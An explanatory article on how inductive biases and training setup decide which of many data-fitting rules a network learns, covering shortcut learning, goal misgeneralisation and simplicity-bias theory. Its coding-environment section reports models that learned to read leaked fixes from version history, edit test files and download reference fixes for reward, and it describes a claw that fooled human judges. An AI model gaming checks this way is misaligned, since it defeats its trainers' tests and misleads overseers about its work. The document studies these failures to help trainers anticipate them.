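# How inductive biases and training setup decide what a learned system does when conditions change

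## What training data decide and what they leave open

Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour nobody writes by hand. A developer sets up a network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the network does well on a collection of examples or tasks. In supervised learning, every example comes with a correct answer, its label, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that answer. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and a reward function scores what happens. The training procedure is usually a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss or raise the reward and then makes that change, often millions of times. The result is a policy, a rule that determines the system's action or output in every situation, including those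 that never came up in training.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations a system trains on, and the deployment distribution is the range and frequency of those it meets in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

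The intended target, the rule the developers wanted the system to learn, was to recognise diseased lungs. The hospital rule is a proxy, an unintended rule or goal that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended target in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In supervised learning, a proxy based on a feature that merely accompanies the label is usually called a shortcut.

### Four pictures and two rules

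Suppose a trainer wants a network to answer "yes" to circles and "no" to squares, and has four labelled pictures to train it on. The network later receives a fifth picture while in use.

| Picture | Label | Rule "yes if circle" | Rule "yes if red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Large blue square | no | no | no |
| Small blue square | no | no | no |
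| Red square (in use) | none | no | yes |

A rule based on size gets only two of the four training pictures right, so training will push the network away from it. The shape and colour rules both score 100%, so the pictures cannot separate them. More pictures of the same kind will not help, because each is again a red circle or a blue square. Both rules give the same answer to it, and their losses stay equal however many are added. The usual check, a test on examples held back at random, fails for the same reason, since those examples also come from the training distribution. Separating the rules requires a distinguishing case, which is a training situation where following the proxy scores worse than following the intended target. α denotes the share of such cases in the training distribution. In the example α is 0, and a larger sample does not change that.

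More than two rules fit the training pictures. Colour and shape together make four kinds of picture, and a rule can answer yes or no to each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training pictures fix the answer for two kinds, leaving four rules: shape, colour, "yes to anything red or round", and "yes only to red circles". Suppose a third feature varies with the other two in training, with a thick outline on every circle and a thin one on every square. There are then eight kinds of picture, the data still fix only two answers, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit perfectly. With k such features, the number of rules that fit is 2 to the power (2ᵏ − 2), which passes a billion at k = 5. Deduction cannot narrow these down. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that logic alone forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, so any prediction about unseen data depends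 on some assumption about how the two are related.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested the shape-and-colour example in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They built training sets in which colour, shape and other cues always varied together, so that any one of them was enough for perfect accuracy. They proved that the parameter settings that solve the task by colour and those that solve it by shape all fit the training data, and that the two groups do not overlap. When they tested the trained networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed, three quite different architectures all relied most on colour, and the ranking of cues was consistent across ten random initialisations. For two of the three, accuracy was near 100% when answers were scored by colour and one third, the chance level for three classes, when they were scored by any other cue.

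Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the trainers wanted the agent to reach lines or yellow things, which also determines whether colour or shape is the proxy. The training data don't record which they wanted.

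### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently under other conditions. The researchers retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. The retrained copies of each system scored about the same on ordinary held-out data, but in every application their scores varied on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a system's behavior.

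They distinguish underspecification from an older worry, that a shortcut really does improve the training score. Their example of the older problem is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the image may have lacked, so the best possible predictor on those data would have used them, and one would expect every well-trained copy to share the fault. Under underspecification, a predictor with the right structure may score just as well as the others, but the pipeline cannot pick it out. Disagreement between copies is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring, since Scimeca and colleagues' networks agreed on colour in run after run even though the data favoured no cue.

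In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had both equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and correct nesting, or had neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy. On new strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, one cluster of models accepted nearly everything, another mostly rejected, and a small third group judged each string by its first bracket alone. The third group cannot have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of data they trained on. If so, a system may follow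 a rule after a shift that does not fit its training data.

### Inductive bias and its sources

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data about equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes him as defining a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the training examples. The word is not a criticism here, since a learner without any such bias could only repeat its examples.

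A bias can be a hard restriction or a soft preference. Wilson (2025) illustrates the difference with polynomials in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. A hard restriction might allow no terms above the first power of x, so the model can only fit a straight line. A soft preference might allow powers up to the fifteenth but add a penalty to the loss, Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, so that higher powers are penalized more heavily. If the data lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients fit them exactly, and the penalty selects the line. If the data bend, the model can still fit a curve. In deep learning, much of the preference is implicit, meaning that nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

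Architecture is one source of the bias that decides between solutions that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in its own two corners, and the network learned the corners. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. Much smaller changes matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small language models and varied the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its intermediate values. Of the two standard choices, one did better on language and code and the other on mathematics. This shows that the activation function affects what a network learns well, but it doesn't show that it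 affects which of two perfect fits the network learns. Li and colleagues' bracket experiments give more direct evidence on that question. Their one-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer ones. Weight decay, a standard pressure towards small parameters, pushed the two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting, so the direction of a bias can depend on the rest of the setup.

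The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, also affects which solution a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained identical networks from the same starting point on three digit-recognition tasks in a row. An optimiser called Shampoo, which takes account of how parameters interact, produced more compact internal representations than two more common optimisers, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, on financial data, the optimiser determined which near-optimal function training produced, even where test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

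Chance in early training can also affect the results of later training. Developers now usually pretrain a system on a large body of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples or tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the initial parameters and the order of the data. Final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all inside the Americas or all outside them. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. It depended on the combination of initial parameters and data order, not on either alone. Pretraining loss was a poor guide to this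 accuracy, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss reached 0.30. The experiment shows that earlier training can bias later training in ways that the usual scores do not measure, though its setting is small and synthetic, so the size of the spread may not carry over to large models.

Earlier training also gives large language models richer biases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them. The framing of the examples, such as the instructions that precede them, is another source of bias.

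Someone who trains a model from scratch can set the architecture, the optimiser and the data, though D'Amour and colleagues observe that people often make such choices for convenience, to keep training running smoothly. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model has fewer options. The architecture is already fixed, as Pascanu and colleagues note, but the trainer can still choose the starting model, the fine-tuning algorithm, and the examples, their order and their framing. A trainer can also set the random seed freely but can hardly predict its effect, so the remaining option is to train several copies and test them.

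Some researchers doubt that "inductive bias" is the right term for a language model's tendency to learn, for example, honesty or scheming. The post *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* uses "generalization propensities" instead. A commenter there remarked that inductive bias generally refers to something at a much lower level than scheming, and the author agreed. The technical literature supports the commenter. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures inductive bias as a tendency towards rougher or smoother curves. *qapr 4 inductive biases*, a review of such research, says that the mathematics is easy to apply to the frequencies of the functions a network favours but very hard to apply to values or deception. High-level tendencies still count as inductive biases under Mitchell's definition, since they too decide between policies that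 fit the data. But the disagreement is partly substantive, because calling both things inductive bias can wrongly suggest that theorems about smooth curves already explain why a model turns out honest.

### Three kinds of failure

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a simulated landscape to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with positive reward for correct visits and negative reward for wrong ones. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, avoiding obstacles well but repeatedly collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system still acts competently after a shift but pursues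 a proxy. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure because the system no longer acted competently towards any goal.

In this usage, "goal" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues require that the system's behaviour solves some task well, that the task is the wrong one, and that the system is capable of the right one. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues instead offer a formal test for goal-directed behaviour.

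A wrongly specified reward is a different problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grab a ball, with rewards based on human judgements. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the judges approved. Scoring the unintended behaviour with the training reward distinguishes the two problems. The claw's behaviour scores well, so the reward is at fault, and the problem can appear without any shift in conditions. The sphere agent's behaviour after the shift scores badly, even though its reward function was correct from the start.

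Misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from a faulty reward in language models. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, misgeneralised when it gave informative answers to harmful questions. Ngo and colleagues treat this as a conjecture. Settling it would require knowing how the human raters would have scored such answers. If they would have approved, the fault lay in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in the same system.

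A competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In the sphere world, doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong bot leads to a large negative total. Langosco and colleagues explain that a capable agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one does harm only by accident. The amount of damage depends on the proxy and on what harm is possible in the environment. In their CoinRun game, where the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, no outcome carried a penalty, so the wrong goal did no more harm than incompetence would have.

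Ngo and colleagues add that work that improves generalisation in the ordinary sense can leave goal misgeneralisation untouched or make it worse. For example, an agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how good those results are. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the estimate is skewed, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

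## Listing the unintended targets that fit the training data

A trainer who wants to know what a system might learn instead of the intended target first needs a list of candidates. With four pictures of circles and squares, it was possible to count every rule that fit. A video game or a software project has far too many features for that, but a trainer can still go through the features one at a time and ask three questions about each:

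1. Does it always accompany reward in training?
2. Does the system need it on the way to reward?
3. Could it be absent in use, or appear there without the reward?

A feature can be an object, a position, a direction, an intermediate step or a background condition, such as the length of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The list should include any feature that accompanies reward or that the system needs to reach it, because a policy that pursues that feature may score well in training. Pursuing it does harm only if the feature can stop accompanying reward or leading to it when the system is in use. For example, if every level an agent ever plays has a coin at the far end, running to the far end works as well as looking for coins.

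The trainer then works out how a policy pursuing each target on the list would score in training, and removes the targets that would score clearly worse than the intended one. Targets that would score only slightly worse should stay, since systems sometimes learn a proxy that fits the training data only roughly.

### Features that accompany reward

Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a collection with program-generated levels that prevent an agent from succeeding by memorising a few layouts. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the episode and is the only source of points, worth 10. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran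 to the end of the level. Although the training levels varied a great deal, the coin was never anywhere else, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

Several features accompany reward in this game, including the rightward direction and the end wall. The researchers separated these two by letting the agent pass through the wall. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its proxy was therefore moving right rather than reaching the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall.

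Whether the agent ignored the coin completely is less clear. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The coin may have influenced that agent slightly, in which case "move right" describes most but not all of its behaviour.

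In the first of two maze experiments, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. This proxy is a location rather than a direction, which matters when designing a test because an agent that seeks a location should stop there, while one that follows a direction should keep going.

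In the second maze experiment, with the yellow line and the yellow gem, the agent had no such position to learn because the line appeared in random places. The line was an ambiguous cue because both its colour and its shape identified it. The agent's 89% preference for the gem comes from 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

A trainer should list both shape and colour as possible unintended targets. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects, most of them new to the agents. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Both research groups used convolutional networks, so that choice of architecture cannot explain the difference by itself.

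Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in succession. After the second stage, these agents still preferred features of the first goal, even when those features had no role in the second task. If a system is trained in several stages, the list should include whatever the earlier stages rewarded.

In a simple enough system, one can work out the whole set of targets that fit. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score of c × cost + s × stops + n × night, where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for weights c, s and n under which the flights Alice chose score highest. Both times she took a non-stop night flight over two flights with one stop. With the prices in the example, her choices require only that

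- 3c ≥ s
- n ≥ c + s
- c + n ≥ s.

Alice's real preferences, c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, satisfy all three conditions, since she dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. But c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 satisfy them too, and an assistant with those weights seeks out expensive night flights. Infinitely many other weights also fit, so we cannot list every exact rule, even with three features. A list of features is still manageable, and it should include a liking for night flights, because both of the flights Alice chose were at night.

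### Steps on the way to reward

In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward. Picking up a key earns nothing, so a trainer who looked only for things that accompany reward could leave keys off the list, even though the agent needs them to earn any reward.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that collected them all and opened chests along the way did well. At test time the researchers reversed the ratio, so half the keys had no use. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys is a proxy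 that is also an instrumental goal, since keys are useful only for opening chests. This proxy never matched the reward exactly, even in training.

Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it further. They gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by asking the user for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. All ten examples had required asking the user for values, and the model behaved as if it had to ask at least once.

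### Conditions that stay the same throughout training

Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' environments, is a 14 × 14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for collecting an apple and loses a point for colliding with a monster. If it holds a shield when it collides, it loses no point, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

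The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists candidate goals for this game. Collecting only apples fails in training because of the monsters, and collecting only shields fails because shields earn nothing. That leaves three goals that might do about equally well in training:

- collect shields and apples
- collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples
- collect exactly five shields, then collect apples.

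According to the post, the agent's behaviour looked most like the first of these. Shah and colleagues put it somewhere between the extremes, because the agent turned somewhat towards apples, though less than the agent trained with longer episodes. A real policy may mix several items on the list.

Shields were worth collecting because there were monsters, a condition nobody would think of as a goal, and the agent's own success removed it. Something similar happened in a game about chopping trees, where trees grow back faster the more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long spell of almost no reward. The condition that had held until then was the agent's lack of skill. A list of unintended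 targets drawn up for a weak system may therefore need revision as the system improves.

Too many conditions stay constant in training to list them all. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which were usually in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" fit its training equally well, but they lead to different bookings once she would rather meet by video. Their other examples of constant conditions include cheap, plentiful clean water in developed countries and the absence of a major world war. Starting from the intended use and asking what will be different there is more practical than starting from everything that never varied in the training data.

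### Leaked answers in coding environments

Language models now learn much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning on real software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before a developer fixed the bug, and it earns a reward if its changes pass a set of tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the copies used in this training often contained the project's full version history, including the later fix. A single command was enough to find the fix, even offline.

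In one run, Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing this history. The model looked at later versions of the project in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Looking there raised average reward by 0.30, where a successful fix scores 1. The leak is easy to miss because the deletion procedure can fail silently while training continues. In an earlier run, the team discovered only after 240 steps that the history had not been deleted. They now check that no trace of the later versions remains, rather than checking that the deletion commands ran.

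Asking the three questions would have put this shortcut on the list. The fix was present in the training copies, finding it brought reward, and it will be absent in use because nobody has yet fixed a new bug. But a trainer would have had to think of the version history as a feature of the task. The list needs to cover everything the system can reach, including files the trainers consider incidental.

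Liu and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, and it is reasonable to blame the reward setup, since copying the fix scores well in training. The case still resembles CoinRun in that copying the fix does repair the bug, just as running right did reach the coin, and the policy stops working when the fix is no longer available. A trainer can list the behaviour without first deciding which label is right.

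Other teams have found the same leak and several more. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents read the version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases before the team added defences, edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models also copied working code from build folders and from a second copy of the source code. Deleting the version history would not have prevented this copying, so a trainer who finds one copy of the answer should look for others.

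An audit of an untrained or weaker model may also understate the problem. Liu and colleagues tested models with both the history and the internet available. A 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts, and 19 of those successes relied on such loopholes. A 9-billion-parameter model exploited them much less, yet a model of that size reached 99% in training. If a shortcut is rewarded, reinforcement learning needs only a few early discoveries to strengthen it.

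The same team also automated the scoring of candidates. For 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, they had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes and ran them through the scoring program used in training. On 5,351 tasks, about 30%, a wrong fix earned full reward. Here the reward itself is faulty, but the method works for proxies in general. A trainer can test whether an unintended policy would fit the training data by writing out what that policy would do and scoring it.

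### What goal misgeneralisation requires

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail after a shift, which is a capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with reward in training but stops correlating with it later. An agent pursuing the proxy can score well in training only because of the correlation, and pursuing it does harm only once the correlation ends.

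These conditions are easy to meet. As Langosco and colleagues point out, almost every real problem calls for varied training, and complex environments are full of proxies. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the system will learn an unintended target, because the intended target also fits the training data. Which target it learns depends on its inductive biases.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a language-model counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A scored as well as solving the problem, so α was 0. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers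 in random positions, and compared them with models trained on shuffled answers.

Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled answers. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, compared with 82% after shuffled training. The larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on the same questions with the same reward, kept high accuracy and seldom fell back on A. All of these models could have learned the proxy, but only some did. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than some of the Qwen models that did not learn it.

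Some of the models that failed had clearly kept their mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the correct answer in its written reasoning and then chose a wrong option, usually A. Another language model, used as a judge, found this in about 66% of Qwen's responses, while a simpler check for the right number found it in 19%. By either measure, a loss of ability doesn't fully explain the failures.

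### A candidate list for CoinRun

The table applies the procedure to CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues set it up. Some of the candidates come from their experiments and from *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, and the rest come from applying the three questions to the game's other features. The last column covers only the agent trained with the coin always at the end. An agent trained with coins in random places could still have learned to seek anything with the coin's colour, because the coin has the same colour and shape wherever it is placed.

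| Candidate target | Why it might fit the training levels | Case that would separate it from "collect the coin" | Evidence from the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving right (direction) | The coin is always to the right of the start | A coin partway along the level, away from the agent's usual route | Fits: the agent ran past coins and through the end wall |
| Go to the end wall (location) | The coin is always next to the wall | A coin far from the wall | Counts against it: the agent did not stop at a wall it could pass through |
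| Collect the coin, then go to the end | The coin is at the end | A coin partway along, in a version where touching it does not end the episode | Counts against it: the agent generally skipped the coin |
| Go to anything with the coin's colour (ambiguous cue) | The coin always has the same colour and shape | A recoloured coin alongside a different object in the original colour | Counts against it: the agent generally skipped a coin with the usual colour |
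| Get past as many obstacles as possible (instrumental goal) | The agent has to pass obstacles to reach the coin | A coin near the start, with obstacles beyond it | Fits the skipped coins, since running to the end also passes the most obstacles |
| Stay alive (instrumental goal) | It does not fit by itself, since waiting in a safe place earns nothing | None needed | Crossed out on its training score |

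## Predicting which target the learner will pick up

Several targets on the CoinRun list earn full reward in every training level, so we cannot rank them by training score. Ranking them requires knowing something about the learner, especially what it learns easily.

The two properties of a feature that matter most are its predictivity and its availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines both, following Hermann and colleagues. Predictivity is the fraction of training examples in which the feature points to the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature and use it. In the four pictures of circles and squares, colour and shape were equally predictive, so only availability could determine which one the network learned. More often the features differ in both respects, and a learner may learn the less predictive feature because it is more available.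 A useful theory has to quantify how much predictivity the learner will give up for availability.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple features and functions before complex ones, or instead of them, which is called simplicity bias. This is probably part of why networks generalise at all, since many rules fit any training set and the simple ones are often right. The bias does harm when an unintended rule is simpler than the intended one.

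Two papers from 2020 drew attention to the harm. Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for a range of failures, including that of the X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals. Harshay Shah and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Goal Misgeneralization*) examined the bias itself in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. According to Paren's summary, they showed that a network may rely on the simplest feature alone, and that the bias can hurt generalisation even when the simpler feature is the less predictive one. Two common remedies, combining several trained networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did little to help.

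Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature simple. Harshay Shah's group measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. Paren lists other definitions, under which a feature is simple if it varies slowly across inputs, if a model with few parameters can learn it, or if a linear classifier can read it off an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, because each roughly tracks the amount of information needed to describe the function. Even so, a ranking of features from one setup may not hold in another. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers relied on colour more than shape, while Brown and Young's maze agents tended to do the opposite.

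### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the trade between simplicity and predictivity into a sum. Imagine a sender who has to transmit all the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a rule that predicts the labels and then transmit whatever information is still missing. With N training examples, the cost is

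total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained.

The theory is that a trained network learns the rule that makes this total smallest. For each rule, the first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data, N, so the rule with the smallest total can change as N increases.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a more complex rule takes 500 bits and is right 99% of the time. If a rule predicts a yes-or-no label correctly with probability p and its errors follow no further pattern, correcting its predictions takes an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per example. That is 0.469 bits for the shortcut and 0.081 for the complex rule.

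| Training examples | Total with the shortcut | Total with the complex rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 bits | 508 bits | Shortcut |
| 1,000 | 479 bits | 581 bits | Shortcut |
| 2,000 | 948 bits | 662 bits | Complex rule |
| 10,000 | 4,700 bits | 1,308 bits | Complex rule |

The complex rule takes 490 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.388 bits on each example, so its total becomes smaller after about 1,260 examples. If both rules are always right in training, there are no errors to encode, and the totals stay at 10 bits for the shortcut and 500 for the complex rule. The shortcut's total is then smaller however much data the trainer adds.

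The same sum shows the effect of distinguishing cases. Suppose the intended target is the 500-bit rule and is always right, while the shortcut fails only on the distinguishing cases, which make up a share α of the data. The intended target then takes fewer total bits than the shortcut after about 1,050 examples if α is 10%, about 6,100 if α is 1%, and about 43,000 if α is 0.1%. The number of distinguishing cases among those examples falls from about 104 to 61 to 43, because each exception takes more bits to encode when exceptions are rarer.

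Real networks have no stated description length, so Marty and colleagues estimate one from how fast a network learns. They train a fresh network on a few examples, measure how badly it predicts the next batch, train another on more examples, and continue until the predictions stop improving. They then add up the loss above its final level to estimate the description length of the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. To estimate the description length for a single feature, they shuffle all the other features in the training data so that only that one still predicts the label.

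The experiments testing the theory used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether a digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and in some experiments the last column of pixels contained a small pattern that served as a watermark. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. The theory predicts that networks trained on little data will use colour and those trained on more will use shape. The trained networks did this, and the change from colour to shape came at about the predicted amount of data.

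The researchers then varied how reliable the features were and how many watermark patterns a network would have to memorise. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched less abruptly than the theory predicts. Near the switch point they used some of both features, whereas in the theory the learner drops one and takes up the other.

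In the second experiment, more data made the networks do worse after a shift. The images came in equal numbers from two sources. In one source high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed, so colour alone did not predict the label. The watermark identified the source, and the source and colour together determined the label exactly. To use this combination, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so a network that relied on shape could be right at most 85% of the time.

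At intermediate amounts of data, the networks relied mostly on shape. With more data they switched to the watermark, which was harder to learn but more accurate in training. That rule would fail on images from a new source with unfamiliar watermarks. So there can be a middle range of dataset sizes in which networks learn the intended rule, because smaller datasets don't rule out a simple shortcut and larger ones are enough to learn a complex one. Collecting more of the same data helps only if the intended target is also the most predictive rule available. A trainer can often check this by looking for anything in the input that predicts the label better than the intended features do.

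The theory also leaves out how long training takes. Paren trained networks on parity problems, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this feature harder to find but no less predictive. For transformers with a fixed training budget, more distinct examples could lower the final accuracy. In one comparison, a model twice as wide, trained for twice as many steps on 240,000 examples, did worse than the smaller one trained on 8,000. The larger model's accuracy was low even on its training data, so it had not finished learning. The effect weakened when Paren lengthened training in proportion to the data, but it didn't disappear. A switch that the theory predicts at some amount of data may therefore not happen if training stops too early.

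### Which feature gradient descent learns first

Another line of theory follows training from its first step. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified network that adds the outputs of two parts, one that receives only the intended feature and one that receives only the shortcut. The intended feature always agrees with the label, and the shortcut agrees with it in a fraction q of the training examples. The strengths of the intended feature and the shortcut, β_c and β_s, determine how much learning from one example changes the output on others.

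At the start, the network's average output is zero and every example pulls on it equally hard. All the examples pull the intended feature's contribution in the right direction, so it grows at the rate β_c/2. For the shortcut, a fraction q of the examples pull one way and the remaining 1 − q pull the other way, which leaves a net pull of 2q − 1 and a growth rate of β_s(2q − 1)/2. The network therefore learns the shortcut faster when

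β_s(2q − 1) > β_c.

With β_s = 2 and β_c = 1, the threshold is q = 0.75. In this model α is 1 − q, so distinguishing cases would have to make up more than a quarter of the data for the intended feature to get ahead at the start. Equivalently, the shortcut gets ahead when q > ½ + β_c/(2β_s). A shortcut no stronger than the intended feature therefore never gets ahead, and even an extremely strong one has to agree with the label more than half the time.

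While the learner relies more on the shortcut than on the intended target, the loss on distinguishing cases rises above its starting value and the loss on the other examples falls. Fazla and Hashemi saw a similar order of learning in a standard image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds. They separated the birds from the backgrounds by hand and found that the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

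The threshold applies only to the beginning of training. Under the same equations, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong keep a high loss and later dominate the gradient. The shortcut's contribution to the output settles at ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), or about 0.55 when q is 0.75, while the intended feature's contribution keeps growing and eventually overtakes it. If q is 1, the shortcut gets no examples wrong, so whichever feature contributes more early in training continues to do so.

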